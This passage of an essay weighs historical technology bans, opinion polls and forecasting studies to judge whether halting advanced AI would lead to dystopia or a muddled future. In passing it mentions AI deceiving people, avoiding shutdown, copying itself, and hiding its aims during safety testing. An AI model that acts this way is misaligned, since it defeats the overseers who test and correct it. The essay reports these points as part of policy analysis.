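Electricity companies also had less need for new plants. From 1960 to 1972 demand grew by 7.1% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. From 1973 to 1982 it grew by only 2.6% a year, a rate at which doubling would take 27 years. Companies had planned for the earlier growth to continue, and even after all the cancellations their spare capacity rose from 21% to 33%.

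They were also short of money. At the start of the 1970s, almost 80% of them had one of the two highest credit ratings, but by the early 1980s fewer than a quarter did. High interest rates hurt nuclear power most, because most of a plant's cost comes before it earns anything. But slow construction alone did not make plants several times more expensive. In an Office of Technology Assessment example with 7% inflation and 12% interest, taking twelve years to build a plant instead of eight raised its cost by only about 14% after inflation.

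Slow growth in demand explains why companies ordered few plants of any kind, but they cut back most on nuclear. They cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units as coal units, and in the early 1980s they still planned to open 43 gigawatts of new coal plants between 1988 and 1991, compared with 11 gigawatts of nuclear. The most likely reason is cost. In about a decade, the cost of a new nuclear plant had risen to more than five times its earlier level after inflation, while the cost of a coal plant had roughly tripled.

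People still dispute how much of that increase came from regulation. Manufacturers had sold some early reactors at a fixed price and absorbed the overruns, so part of the later rise came from buyers paying costs that had previously been hidden. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, studied five decades of American data and attributed over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. They also found that plants built to existing designs cost more than the first of their kind, although experience should have made them cheaper. Regulation may still have caused some of these costs, since changing rules mean more supervision. But management clearly mattered too. Under the same federal regulator, the Shoreham plant on Long Island was expected to cost about $3,500 per kilowatt and the McGuire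 plant in North Carolina $840.

Others blame rising reactor costs mostly on government. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* accuses progressive supporters of nuclear power of denying, out of dislike for deregulation, that regulation raised costs. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, calls the rise a policy choice, because some other countries avoided it. AI Impacts reports that South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. So reactors don't have to be so expensive, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regulation, because South Korean builders also have more recent experience.

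Cheap natural gas later helped keep the gap open. Pielke notes in the second part of his series that American electricity generation from gas has more than tripled since 2000, while nuclear output has stayed flat. Gas plants can be expensive to run, but they are cheap to build, so investors risk less money at the start.

Strict rules and weak demand therefore probably both held back nuclear power. If electricity demand had kept doubling every ten years, electricity companies would have had a much stronger reason to pay the higher prices or lobby against the rules. AI regulators would face an industry with very fast-growing sales, so nuclear power is a weaker precedent for a ratchet on AI than it seems.

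### What the country burned instead

AI Impacts estimated the harm by supposing that nuclear plants supplied another 20% of American electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. It used death rates from the website Our World in Data: 25 deaths per TWh for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power, including deaths from accidents.

| Fuel that nuclear power would have replaced | Deaths avoided per year | Climate damage avoided per year | Saving on electricity per year |
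|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | about 20,000 | about $30 billion | about $16 billion |
| Natural gas | about 2,000 | about $20 billion | close to zero |

Over thirty years, this would be between 60,000 and 600,000 early deaths. The higher figure is more relevant to the 1980s and 1990s, when extra reactors would mostly have replaced coal, and the lower figure to recent years. Both figures are rough because they apply one death rate to every coal plant, although plants with good filters kill fewer people. The estimate of money saved assumes that better rules would have made nuclear power much cheaper than coal.

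The climate estimate is easier to check. C2ES's *Nuclear Energy* calculates that existing American reactors prevent 437 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. Those reactors produce roughly 800 TWh a year, the amount AI Impacts imagined adding. A second fleet that size would therefore have prevented about the same amount of emissions again, roughly 9% of the country's current emissions from energy.

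These losses did not bring the country close to dystopia. American income per person more than doubled between 1978 and 2023, and elections and courts kept working. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. At that value, the worst case in the table comes to about $250 billion a year, or just under 1% of today's output. That is a very large loss from one policy, but most people never noticed it, because air pollution kills by making ordinary heart and lung disease more common.

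### A partial stop, and a revival

Other countries made different choices about nuclear power. France now gets about 70% of its electricity from it. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In a second referendum in 2011, 94% of voters rejected a plan to build new ones. China's nuclear output has grown by almost 800% in two decades, according to Pielke.

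The economist Robin Hanson has called nuclear energy the classic example of a change that its opponents blocked indefinitely. A reader replied with counts of operating reactors, including 94 in the United States and 63 in China. Hanson answered that the potential had been vastly larger. Both are right, but the reader's point matters more for AI. For people worried about nuclear waste, halving the number of plants roughly halves the problem. But AI Impacts argues that if a single powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, rules that worked only as well as the nuclear ones would not be good enough.

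Heninger argues more convincingly that American regulation held back invention in the whole field, even while other countries went on building reactors. Countries that build reactors today still use types developed before 1970. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, for example, follows an American one that ran from 1965 to 1969. A stop on AI aims to prevent new capabilities, so this evidence supports the view that it could work.

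The American gap ended in 2013, when work began on two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They cost about twice the original estimate. The second began commercial operation in April 2024, according to EIA's *How many nuclear power plants are in the United States*. The owners of two similar reactors in South Carolina abandoned them when the expected cost rose from $9.8 billion to $25 billion, according to the Institute for Progress.

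The government and the technology companies have since become much keener on nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new licences within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. ClearPath's *Nuclear 101* lists three retired plants whose owners want to restart them: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and Crane in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy Crane's electricity for its data centres, so demand from AI is helping to revive nuclear power, the best-known precedent for stopping AI. So far the revival consists mostly of plans. In its 2026 baseline projection, EIA expects nuclear capacity to stay about level and its share of electricity to fall from 17% in 2025 to between 12% and 15% by 2050.

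### Other technologies that people held back

*Solar geoengineering* means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles high into the atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates in its companion study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), that the direct cost would be $1–10 billion a year and the benefit $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No general law forbids research on it, but most climate scientists have opposed it, which makes funding hard to find, and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. In 2024, the city council of Alameda, California, shut down an outdoor test of a machine that sprayed sea salt, as Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports.

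This restraint has lasted for decades but looks fragile. When the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the subject in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. An opinion article in CleanTechnica (2026) warns that private firms such as Stardust are developing the technology for profit with little regulation. Waiting has probably done little harm so far, because most of the damage from warming is still to come. The trillion-dollar benefit depends on the method working without serious side effects, and scientists can't find out whether it would without experiments.

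In a *human challenge trial*, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then infect them on purpose, which shows quickly whether it works. Ethics committees seldom allow this. Researchers ran at least 60 such trials between 1970 and 2018, but none for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way. AI Impacts thinks earlier challenge trials might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. The gain is uncertain, since companies would still have needed large trials to look for rare side effects, and time to increase production.

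Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries, but their vaccines worked less well. Heninger takes this as a sign that the best research does not simply move wherever the rules are loosest. A reader of *What we've learned so far from our Technological Temptations project* suggested that medicine resembles AI more than nuclear power does, because in both fields the rules have to govern the research as well as the finished product.

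*Germline editing* changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants inherit. It costs far less than building a reactor. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. No one else has announced such a birth. Laws in many countries and the disapproval of other scientists have held the practice back. This has done little harm so far, because most parents who fear passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead. A few American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025, so this restraint too may weaken.

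In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett lists the 1958 halt to atmospheric nuclear tests among the temporary moratoriums that turned into lasting bans. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and that year exploded the most powerful bomb in history. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against testing in the air, in space and under water. France and China did not sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and no country has done so since. Members gave up little by signing, since they could still test underground, and other countries could detect a breach from the fallout.

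Biological weapons are the most worrying precedent. A 1925 treaty banned their use, and a 1972 convention banned developing and keeping them. The Soviet Union joined the convention, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which officials blamed on tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The convention had no inspectors, so one of its leading members could cheat for nearly twenty years. No country openly has such weapons today, but armies have little use for them anyway, because germs act slowly and can infect their own side.

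Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming emperors of China sent fleets of huge ships as far as East Africa. The court then stopped paying for them because officials disliked the expense and the government had a land frontier to defend. Heninger estimates that this delayed colonialism by about fifty years and may have affected China's development for centuries, though he isn't sure that colonialism counts as a technology. China's decision didn't stop European voyages, and the Portuguese reached India by sea in 1498, 65 years after the last Chinese voyage ended.

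Biologists quickly ended one famous moratorium. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume under safety rules that matched the danger of each experiment. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years, when the accidents people had feared did not happen. The rules loosened because biologists could agree on what made an experiment safe enough. Barnett doubts that anyone could agree on this for advanced AI, since a dangerous system might hide its aims during testing, so he expects governments to keep extending a pause.

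### Bans that failed

A reader of Heninger's essay complained that he had listed only successes, and named four failures: the attempts to stop alcohol, illegal drugs and file sharing, and China's attempt to keep silk-making to itself. The reader thought all four failed because people could make or copy these things cheaply and without anyone noticing.

The United States banned the sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level at first, then recovered to 60–70%, so even this failed ban had some effect. Illegal drugs have stayed widely available despite enormous efforts to stop the trade. Enforcement has also put many people in prison, including more than 300,000 in the United States on a typical day. The drug war comes closer than any of Heninger's examples to the future Barnett fears, in which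 a state uses more and more force against something people can do at home. It has caused great suffering, but it has not turned the United States into a police state.

File sharing declined after companies began selling cheap legal streaming, which reduced it more than lawsuits had. Chinese producers kept silk-making mostly to themselves for well over a thousand years, but the secrecy eventually failed. The technique spread to neighbouring countries, and in about 552 monks smuggled silkworm eggs to Constantinople.

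All four were attempts to stop people from using or copying something that already existed, which Heninger considers much harder than preventing an invention. They provide little evidence about the early years of a stop on AI, but they would become relevant if someone worked out how to build advanced AI and the method leaked.

### Where AI fits

The ratings below are rough judgements. "Gain from cheating" means what a person, firm or country could expect to win by going ahead while others held back.

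| Technology | Cost of entry | Detection | Gain from cheating | Substitutes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (US) | Very high | Easy | Small | Good: coal and gas | No new starts for about 35 years |
| Solar geoengineering | Low for a test, high for a full programme | Hard for a test, easy for a full programme | Small for firms, large for some countries | Partial: cutting emissions | Few outdoor tests |
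| Challenge trials | Moderate | Easy | Small | Good: ordinary trials | Rare since 1970 |
| Germline editing | Low | Hard | Small | Good: embryo screening | One known breach |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Very high | Easy | Moderate | Good: underground tests | None since 1980 |
| Biological weapons | Moderate | Hard | Small | Good: other weapons | One vast secret programme |
| Ming voyages | Very high | Easy | Large | Partial: trade closer to home | Europeans sailed instead |
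| Recombinant DNA | Low | Hard | Large | Poor | Pause ended within a year |
| Alcohol | Very low | Hard | Large | Poor | Ban repealed after 13 years |
| Illegal drugs | Low | Hard | Large | Poor | Trade continues |
| File sharing | Almost none | Hard | Small | Good, once streaming began | Declined |
| Silk-making | Low | Hard | Large | Poor | Secret lost after more than 1,000 years |
| Advanced AI today | Very high | Fairly easy | Very large | Partial: existing AI | |
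| Advanced AI if training becomes cheap | Low | Hard | Very large | Partial: existing AI | |

Whether a ban works depends less than one might expect on how hard the technology is to take up or how easily its use can be detected. Germline editing is cheap and easy to hide, yet hardly anyone does it, because there is little to gain and most parents have an alternative. The bans that failed most clearly were on things people badly wanted and could not replace.

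Advanced AI today looks like nuclear power in its cost and how easily it can be detected, but the reward for going ahead looks more like that of alcohol or the Ming voyages. Another reader of Heninger's essay pointed out that a nuclear plant takes six to eight years to build and longer to repay its cost, whereas a company can train and sell an AI model within a year. AI Impacts considers the biggest reason to doubt its own cases to be uncertainty about who would have gained from the technologies. Cleaner air from nuclear power would have benefited millions of people, but no company could have charged them for it, whereas the owner of an advanced AI could charge its customers directly.

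Only two earlier cases in the table combine a high cost of entry, easy detection and a large reward. One is a full programme of solar geoengineering, which no country has yet tried. The other is the Ming voyages, where another power, Portugal, had gone ahead within 65 years. The comparison between the voyages and AI has an obvious weakness, because Ming China and Portugal had no agreement and Portugal had no reason to fear ocean travel itself. It still supports the view that one country stopping alone would mostly delay advanced AI, and falling training costs would shorten that delay.

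### How to choose an analogy

A list of technologies that people stopped can show that stops are possible, but not how often they succeed. If governments had tried to stop a hundred technologies and failed with eighty, the other twenty would still make a long list. Anyone estimating the chance that a stop on AI would hold therefore needs to count the failures too.

His list is better suited to showing what life is like after a stop succeeds, since only successful stops can show this. Stopping the technology did not produce a dictatorship in any of his examples, though some of the countries already had one. But governments may have avoided harsh measures because these technologies were easy to give up, and the examples can't show what governments would do to stop something that people wanted much more.

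In 2007, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong reported a test of whether analogies help forecasters, using a method they called *structured analogies*. They gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, with identities disguised, and asked what the people involved would decide. Each expert listed similar past cases, rated how similar each one was, and matched each case's outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then used a fixed rule to turn these answers into a forecast, so that the experts could not lean towards the answer they preferred.

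Experts who simply gave their opinion were right 32% of the time, compared with about 28% for guessing. Those who used the structured method were right 46% of the time, and those who also could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. Analogies seem to help, provided that people compare several of them and write down the similarities before drawing a conclusion. But even the best group was wrong 40% of the time, and it was choosing from a short list of outcomes in disputes that were soon over. Nobody has shown that the method works for questions about the next century.

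Heninger's essay does not follow this method, because he chose the examples himself, knew how they had ended, and did not rate how closely they resembled AI. The table above was also made with the outcomes known, which makes it easy to see a small reward for cheating in a case where few people cheated. A fairer test would ask people who did not know the outcomes to rate the cases. An expert who judged nuclear power the closest match to AI would predict decades of delay, while one who chose the Ming voyages would expect a rival to take over.

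### What fifty years can tell us about a thousand

Most of these stops are about fifty years old or younger. The table shows how likely a stop would be to last if it had a constant chance of failing each year.

| Yearly chance of failure | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

In every row, it is unsurprising for a stop to last fifty years. Seeing one last that long favours the bottom row over the top row by less than two to one, yet the two rows differ completely on what happens over a thousand years. The same evidence can therefore help estimate whether a stop will last a century, but it is of little help for a millennium.

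If the cases were independent, having more of them would help show how often stops fail. Six stops that each had a 1% chance of failing per year would all last fifty years only about 5% of the time, so six successes would be good evidence of a lower rate. The actual record is weaker evidence. The American gap in nuclear construction ended after about 35 years, the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons convention from the start, and researchers chose many of the other examples because they had lasted. The modern stops also depend on the same few powerful governments and the long peace between them, so a single large war could end several at once.

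## What experts and the public believe, and the part intuition plays

People who forecast a world without advanced AI have few precedents to draw on, so they have to rely heavily on their own judgement. Pollsters have asked Americans how fast they want AI to develop, and researchers have asked experts what they expect it to do. But these surveys don't cover whether stopping AI would lead to dystopia or to an ordinary, muddled future, which is what Heninger and his critics disagree about.

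### Support for a ban

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, published a statement in October calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The pause would be indefinite, with governments keeping the ban until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported going ahead. The signatories included Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Fortune, 2025).

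The institute released a poll at the same time. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which would far outdo the best people at almost all mental work, and said whether and how they wanted it developed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% answered never, and another 34% wanted to wait for confirmation that it could be made safe and controllable. Fortune gave only the sum, 64%, as the share who wanted proof of safety first, which doesn't separate people who never want it developed from those who would wait.

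Fewer people want a permanent stop to AI at the level of human experts, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 17% wanted no one ever to develop it, and 40% wanted to wait until it was safe and controllable.

The firm also asked about several policies one at a time. In those questions, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. At least 37% must have supported both, so many people seem to have approved of caution in general rather than chosen between the two.

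The way the firm ran the poll may have affected some of the results. Respondents read that many AI researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in months or even weeks, a claim other researchers dispute. The firm also found that people who knew more about AI worried more about it. For example, 79% of the top scorers on a quiz thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid a shutdown. People who worry about AI are more likely to have heard of both, so the quiz partly measured worry.

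Survey wording also makes a large difference. In 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules, found that 72% of Americans wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes another survey from that year, in which people could also say that the pace was fine. 30% chose that answer, 19% were unsure, 2.5% thought progress was too slow, and about half thought it was too fast.

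In the 2025 poll, two thirds of respondents expected someone to develop superhuman AI, while 23% expected technical obstacles or the government to prevent it. Respondents did not have to say whether a world under a ban would prosper, stagnate or turn into a police state. The closest they came was rating reasons for and against development. Of those polled, 58% thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to go ahead, and 66% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to. At least 24% must have accepted both reasons, and they presumably realised that a ban would mean giving up possible benefits.

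We can't tell from people's support for a ban how they expect a future without AI to turn out. Alexander favours short pauses even though he expects a world without AI to go very badly. Someone else could expect a comfortable future without AI and still oppose a ban because they hope AI will cure their illness.

### How AI experts compare with the public

In April 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a comparison of AI experts' views with the public's. It surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts, identified through AI conference programmes, between August and October. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. But the two groups had similar views on regulation, with slightly more than half of each worrying more that the government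 would do too little than that it would go too far.

The best evidence on the views of AI researchers worldwide comes from AI Impacts, the group that published Heninger's essay. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues there surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. When asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. These answers are three years old, and opinions may have changed since the companies themselves began asking for a slower pace.

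Neither Pew nor AI Impacts asked about a future without advanced AI. A researcher who gives AI a 5% chance of ending in disaster might think stopping is much safer, or might agree with Alexander that it is much more dangerous. So these polls aren't evidence for either side's forecast, and they don't show whether most people expect a muddled future or fear a dystopia if AI is stopped.

### Two months of argument

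A poll also can't show why informed people disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out by having two groups of eleven people argue about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024).

The sceptical group was made up of nine superforecasters and two experts from the institute's 2022 tournament. Each had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and other well-informed researchers whom the organisers expected to give a figure above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. Because the organisers picked people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups does not show how far experts in general disagree.

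The groups worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the long-run danger. These are the groups' median answers:

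| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm at some point in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
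| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The discussion changed people's minds even less than the first two rows suggest. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public were starting to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed. The best question they found for narrowing the disagreement was whether independent testers would discover that an AI could copy itself and avoid a shutdown. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, on average.

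Such stubbornness is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that among scholars from many fields who had worked with an opponent in this way, about 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

The two groups disagreed mainly about speed. Both expected AI to overtake people at most work within the century, and they gave similar odds of severe harm over a thousand years. But the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium. The median sceptic expected people to remain in charge for four centuries longer than the median concerned participant did. A fifty-year ban would therefore add little safety if the sceptics' timeline is right, because humans would have stayed in control during those years anyway, but it would cover the most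 dangerous decades if the concerned group's is.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that different assumptions lay behind the different dates. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when large mammals died out after humans reached new continents. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps.

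Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about what this last difference means. One asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments in general or only about AI. Another thought the group had to rely on them, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain it, while a sceptic can point out that it has never happened. A third replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with a good forecasting record is a bad sign.

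In the dispute about stopping AI, both sides switch between theory and evidence depending on which danger they are discussing. Barnett wrote that the arguments for an AI catastrophe seemed "abstract and divorced from any firm empirical evidence", yet his own argument that stopping AI would lead to a police state is a theoretical one with five steps. Heninger takes the danger from AI seriously, although no AI has ever caused a catastrophe, but he answers Barnett by pointing to what has usually happened. Neither man is necessarily inconsistent. Barnett supports some of his steps with decades of data on computer prices, and Heninger has more precedents to draw on for stopping a technology than for building a superintelligence. But people on both sides should ask whether they would accept the same kind of argument for a conclusion they disliked.

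The study did not cover what would happen if AI stopped. Its definition of existential catastrophe covers extinction, and a collapse that keeps world population under a million or world output under $1 trillion for at least a million years. That leaves out much of what Belrose fears, such as a permanent world tyranny with a few billion subjects and a working economy.

### How the 1978 thought experiment works

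The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term *intuition pump* in 1980 for a thought experiment designed to produce a strong feeling that some conclusion is right. He first used the term to criticise an argument, but he came to regard good intuition pumps as very useful. He recommended testing them by changing the details to see whether the feeling persists.

Heninger opens *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* with someone in 1978 who learns that the United States will start and finish no new nuclear plants until 2023. The person thinks of nuclear power as the technology of the future, so they suppose that only something terrible, such as a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state, could have held it back. None of these happened, and rising costs and stricter rules were enough. Heninger feels that people who expect dystopia from a halt to AI are making the same sort of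 mistake.

If the person in 1978 was wrong to expect a disaster, the mistake would lie in underestimating how often ordinary causes prevent new plants. Suppose they can imagine 1,000 possible futures, and 50 of them contain a disaster big enough to end reactor building. Suppose they also think ordinary causes would prevent new plants in only 2% of the other 950, or 19 futures. The news about 2023 then leaves 69 futures, and 50 of those, or 72%, contain a disaster, so anyone who starts with these beliefs is right to expect one. If ordinary causes would prevent new plants in 20% of the other 950 instead, the news leaves 240 futures, and only 21% of them contain a disaster.

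So the argument depends on the claim that people greatly underestimate how often ordinary causes stop an important technology. The nuclear case shows that ordinary causes can stop one, but a single case can't show whether this happens 2% or 20% of the time, especially when the writer picked it because he knew how it ended.

Anyone can pick a case that points the other way. If someone in St Petersburg in 1913 had learned that the city's stock exchange would be closed for most of the century, they might have guessed at war, revolution or dictatorship, and Russia went through all three. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes the same habit of picking convenient cases in arguments about long-range forecasting, where supporters list old predictions that came true and sceptics list famous failures.

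Hindsight also makes the person in 1978 look more foolish than they may have been. A reasonable forecast can turn out wrong, and the absence of nuclear war by 2023 doesn't prove that one was unlikely. But anyone who followed the industry in 1978 already knew that reactor orders had collapsed, so they would have had an ordinary explanation. The story is surprising only if the person didn't know this. Spending on AI is still growing very fast, so someone looking at the industry today has less reason to expect an ordinary stop.

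Changing one detail of the story, as Dennett suggests, weakens it further. Heninger's example concerns one country. If the news in 1978 had been that nobody in the world would build another reactor, France, Japan and the Soviet Union would all have had to give up their programmes too. A guess at war or a world authority would then have been much more sensible. A lasting stop to AI would have to hold in nearly every capable country, so it is more like the worldwide case.

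Heninger's story also fits some of his opponents better than others. His character starts with a missing technology and guesses why it is missing. Altman and Alexander instead predict what would follow if AI were missing, and a story about causes does little to discredit that prediction. Barnett's claim is closer to the character's guess, but he gives reasons for it, and anyone refuting him has to answer them.

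A footnote in Heninger's essay contains a closer parallel to Barnett. In 1961 the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for a world authority with irresistible military power, so that no nation could start a nuclear war. Like Barnett, he thought only something close to a world government could contain a dangerous technology permanently. The world never created such an authority, and 65 years later there has been no nuclear war. This is encouraging for Heninger's view, although luck may have played a large part and the threat remains.

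Ord's remark to Wiblin about genetic enhancement has the same form. He thinks that intellectuals from around 1900 would be bewildered to learn that nobody practises it, and would ask whether inspectors sat in laboratories all over the world to prevent it. In fact, nobody practises it because people came to think it was wrong. This example is harder for Barnett to dismiss, because the restraint is nearly worldwide and needs little surveillance. But the history involved more than muddling along. An intellectual in 1910 who guessed that something terrible had happened would have been right, because eugenics lost its respectability largely through what governments did in its name, including forced sterilisation in many countries and mass murder in Nazi Germany.

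Other thought experiments on the subject involve no forecast. An essay published by ZNetwork, a left-wing website, describes an imaginary switch with three positions. Readers can let AI continue as it is, pause it until an independent agency they trust has an acceptable plan, or shut down its development for ever. Their choice shows how they feel about AI. But the switch works instantly, costs nothing and can't be cheated, so it removes every problem that makes Barnett expect a police state. People answering a poll about a ban may well be imagining something similar.

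Heninger says at the start of the essay that his intuition "strongly disagrees with other people here", and he aims only to make that intuition plausible, which he does. His story is a good reason to stop treating "only a catastrophe could stop AI" as obvious, but it gives little support for any particular probability.

### Vivid stories and familiar ones

Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how likely a detailed story is. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people at a conference of professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though a break in relations after an invasion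 can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion made the story easier to believe by giving a reason for the break.

Barnett's forecast is open to this error because all five of his premises have to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be only about 33%. Alexander's argument is less open to it. He lists several dangers and says that some combination of them will do the damage, so adding another danger to the list makes the overall disaster more likely.

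But the muddled future also requires many things to go right. If a society faces five independent dangers in a century, each with a 10% chance of ruining it, it has only a 59% chance of escaping them all. People can easily overlook this because a future in which nothing terrible happens feels like a single event. That future is also the easiest to picture because it looks so much like the present.

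This tendency to favour an option simply because it is how things are now is called *status quo bias*. In 2006 Bostrom and Ord proposed the *reversal test* to detect it. Suppose someone thinks that increasing a certain quantity would make the world worse. We then ask them whether reducing it would also make the world worse. If they say yes, they should be able to explain why the present amount is about the best. If they can't, they probably prefer it because they are used to it.

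Many supporters of a stop want neither more capable AI nor the withdrawal of systems people already use, so they have to explain why today's level of AI is about right. Their answer is that more capable systems might escape human control, while withdrawing existing ones would disrupt businesses for little gain in safety. Bostrom and Ord accept answers of this kind because they count risk and the disruption of a transition as good reasons for leaving something alone. But the answer depends on the danger being real, so someone who doubts it will still suspect status quo bias.

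The speed of progress is harder to defend. Just over a quarter of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed thought the current speed was best for humanity. Companies and investors set that speed by competing, which is very unlikely to have produced the ideal rate.

Critics of a stop can try a similar exercise. Every year so far has passed without advanced AI, and few people would call 2015 a dystopia. Someone who says that 2075 would be a dystopia without AI needs to explain what will have changed by then. Alexander can answer that the dangers he lists will have had time to grow. Someone who simply feels that a world without AI would be bleak may be comparing it with the wonderful future they have come to expect.

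Status quo bias could also help a stop last. Ord told Wiblin that he prefers a moratorium to a pause, because development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas under a moratorium somebody has to make a convincing case for restarting. He thinks a long moratorium might come to seem normal, discourage speculative investment and become easier to maintain. It might also provoke a backlash, or leave many developers waiting just below the limit, ready to race once it was lifted.

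The reversal test applies to people's preferences and is little help in predicting what will happen. Expecting things to stay roughly as they are is often good forecasting. Heninger's prediction that most institutions would carry on is therefore not biased in itself, though his description of the result as good enough might be.

### Where a fear comes from

A commenter on Heninger's essay suspected that fear of a century without AGI was a trick of the mind. Five years earlier, the commenter wrote, the people Heninger quotes could hardly have expected AGI within 30 years and must have thought it might take more than 70. If a century without AGI were so dangerous, they should have been alarmed then, but they hardly mentioned it. The commenter saw nothing since then to justify so much more pessimism, because democracy was already in trouble and the world already unprepared for a pandemic.

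The commenter's explanation was that people both fear AGI and feel excited about it, and look for a belief that makes sense of both feelings. Those who care mainly about people alive today can justify their excitement by what AGI might do for them. Those who care most about the distant future need a different reason, and can find one in the idea that humanity is doomed without AGI. The commenter admitted feeling some of this excitement too, and having nearly accepted the arguments.

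The history in this account is partly wrong. In 2002 Bostrom published a list of threats to humanity's future that included a world government that halts progress, a technological standstill and genetic decline, which make up much of Alexander's list. Alexander himself argued in a 2014 essay, "Meditations on Moloch", that competition would gradually destroy everything people value unless a superintelligence on their side stopped it. The fear may have become more common as AGI came to seem close, but it did not first appear then. People would also have an innocent reason to talk about it more, since hardly anyone worries about the consequences of a ban until one looks possible.

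Even if the commenter were right about the psychology, that would not make the fear false. If a man believes his house is on fire because he had a nightmare about it, the nightmare is no evidence of a fire, but the house may still be burning. He can find out by looking for smoke. Rejecting a belief because of how somebody came to hold it is called the *genetic fallacy*.

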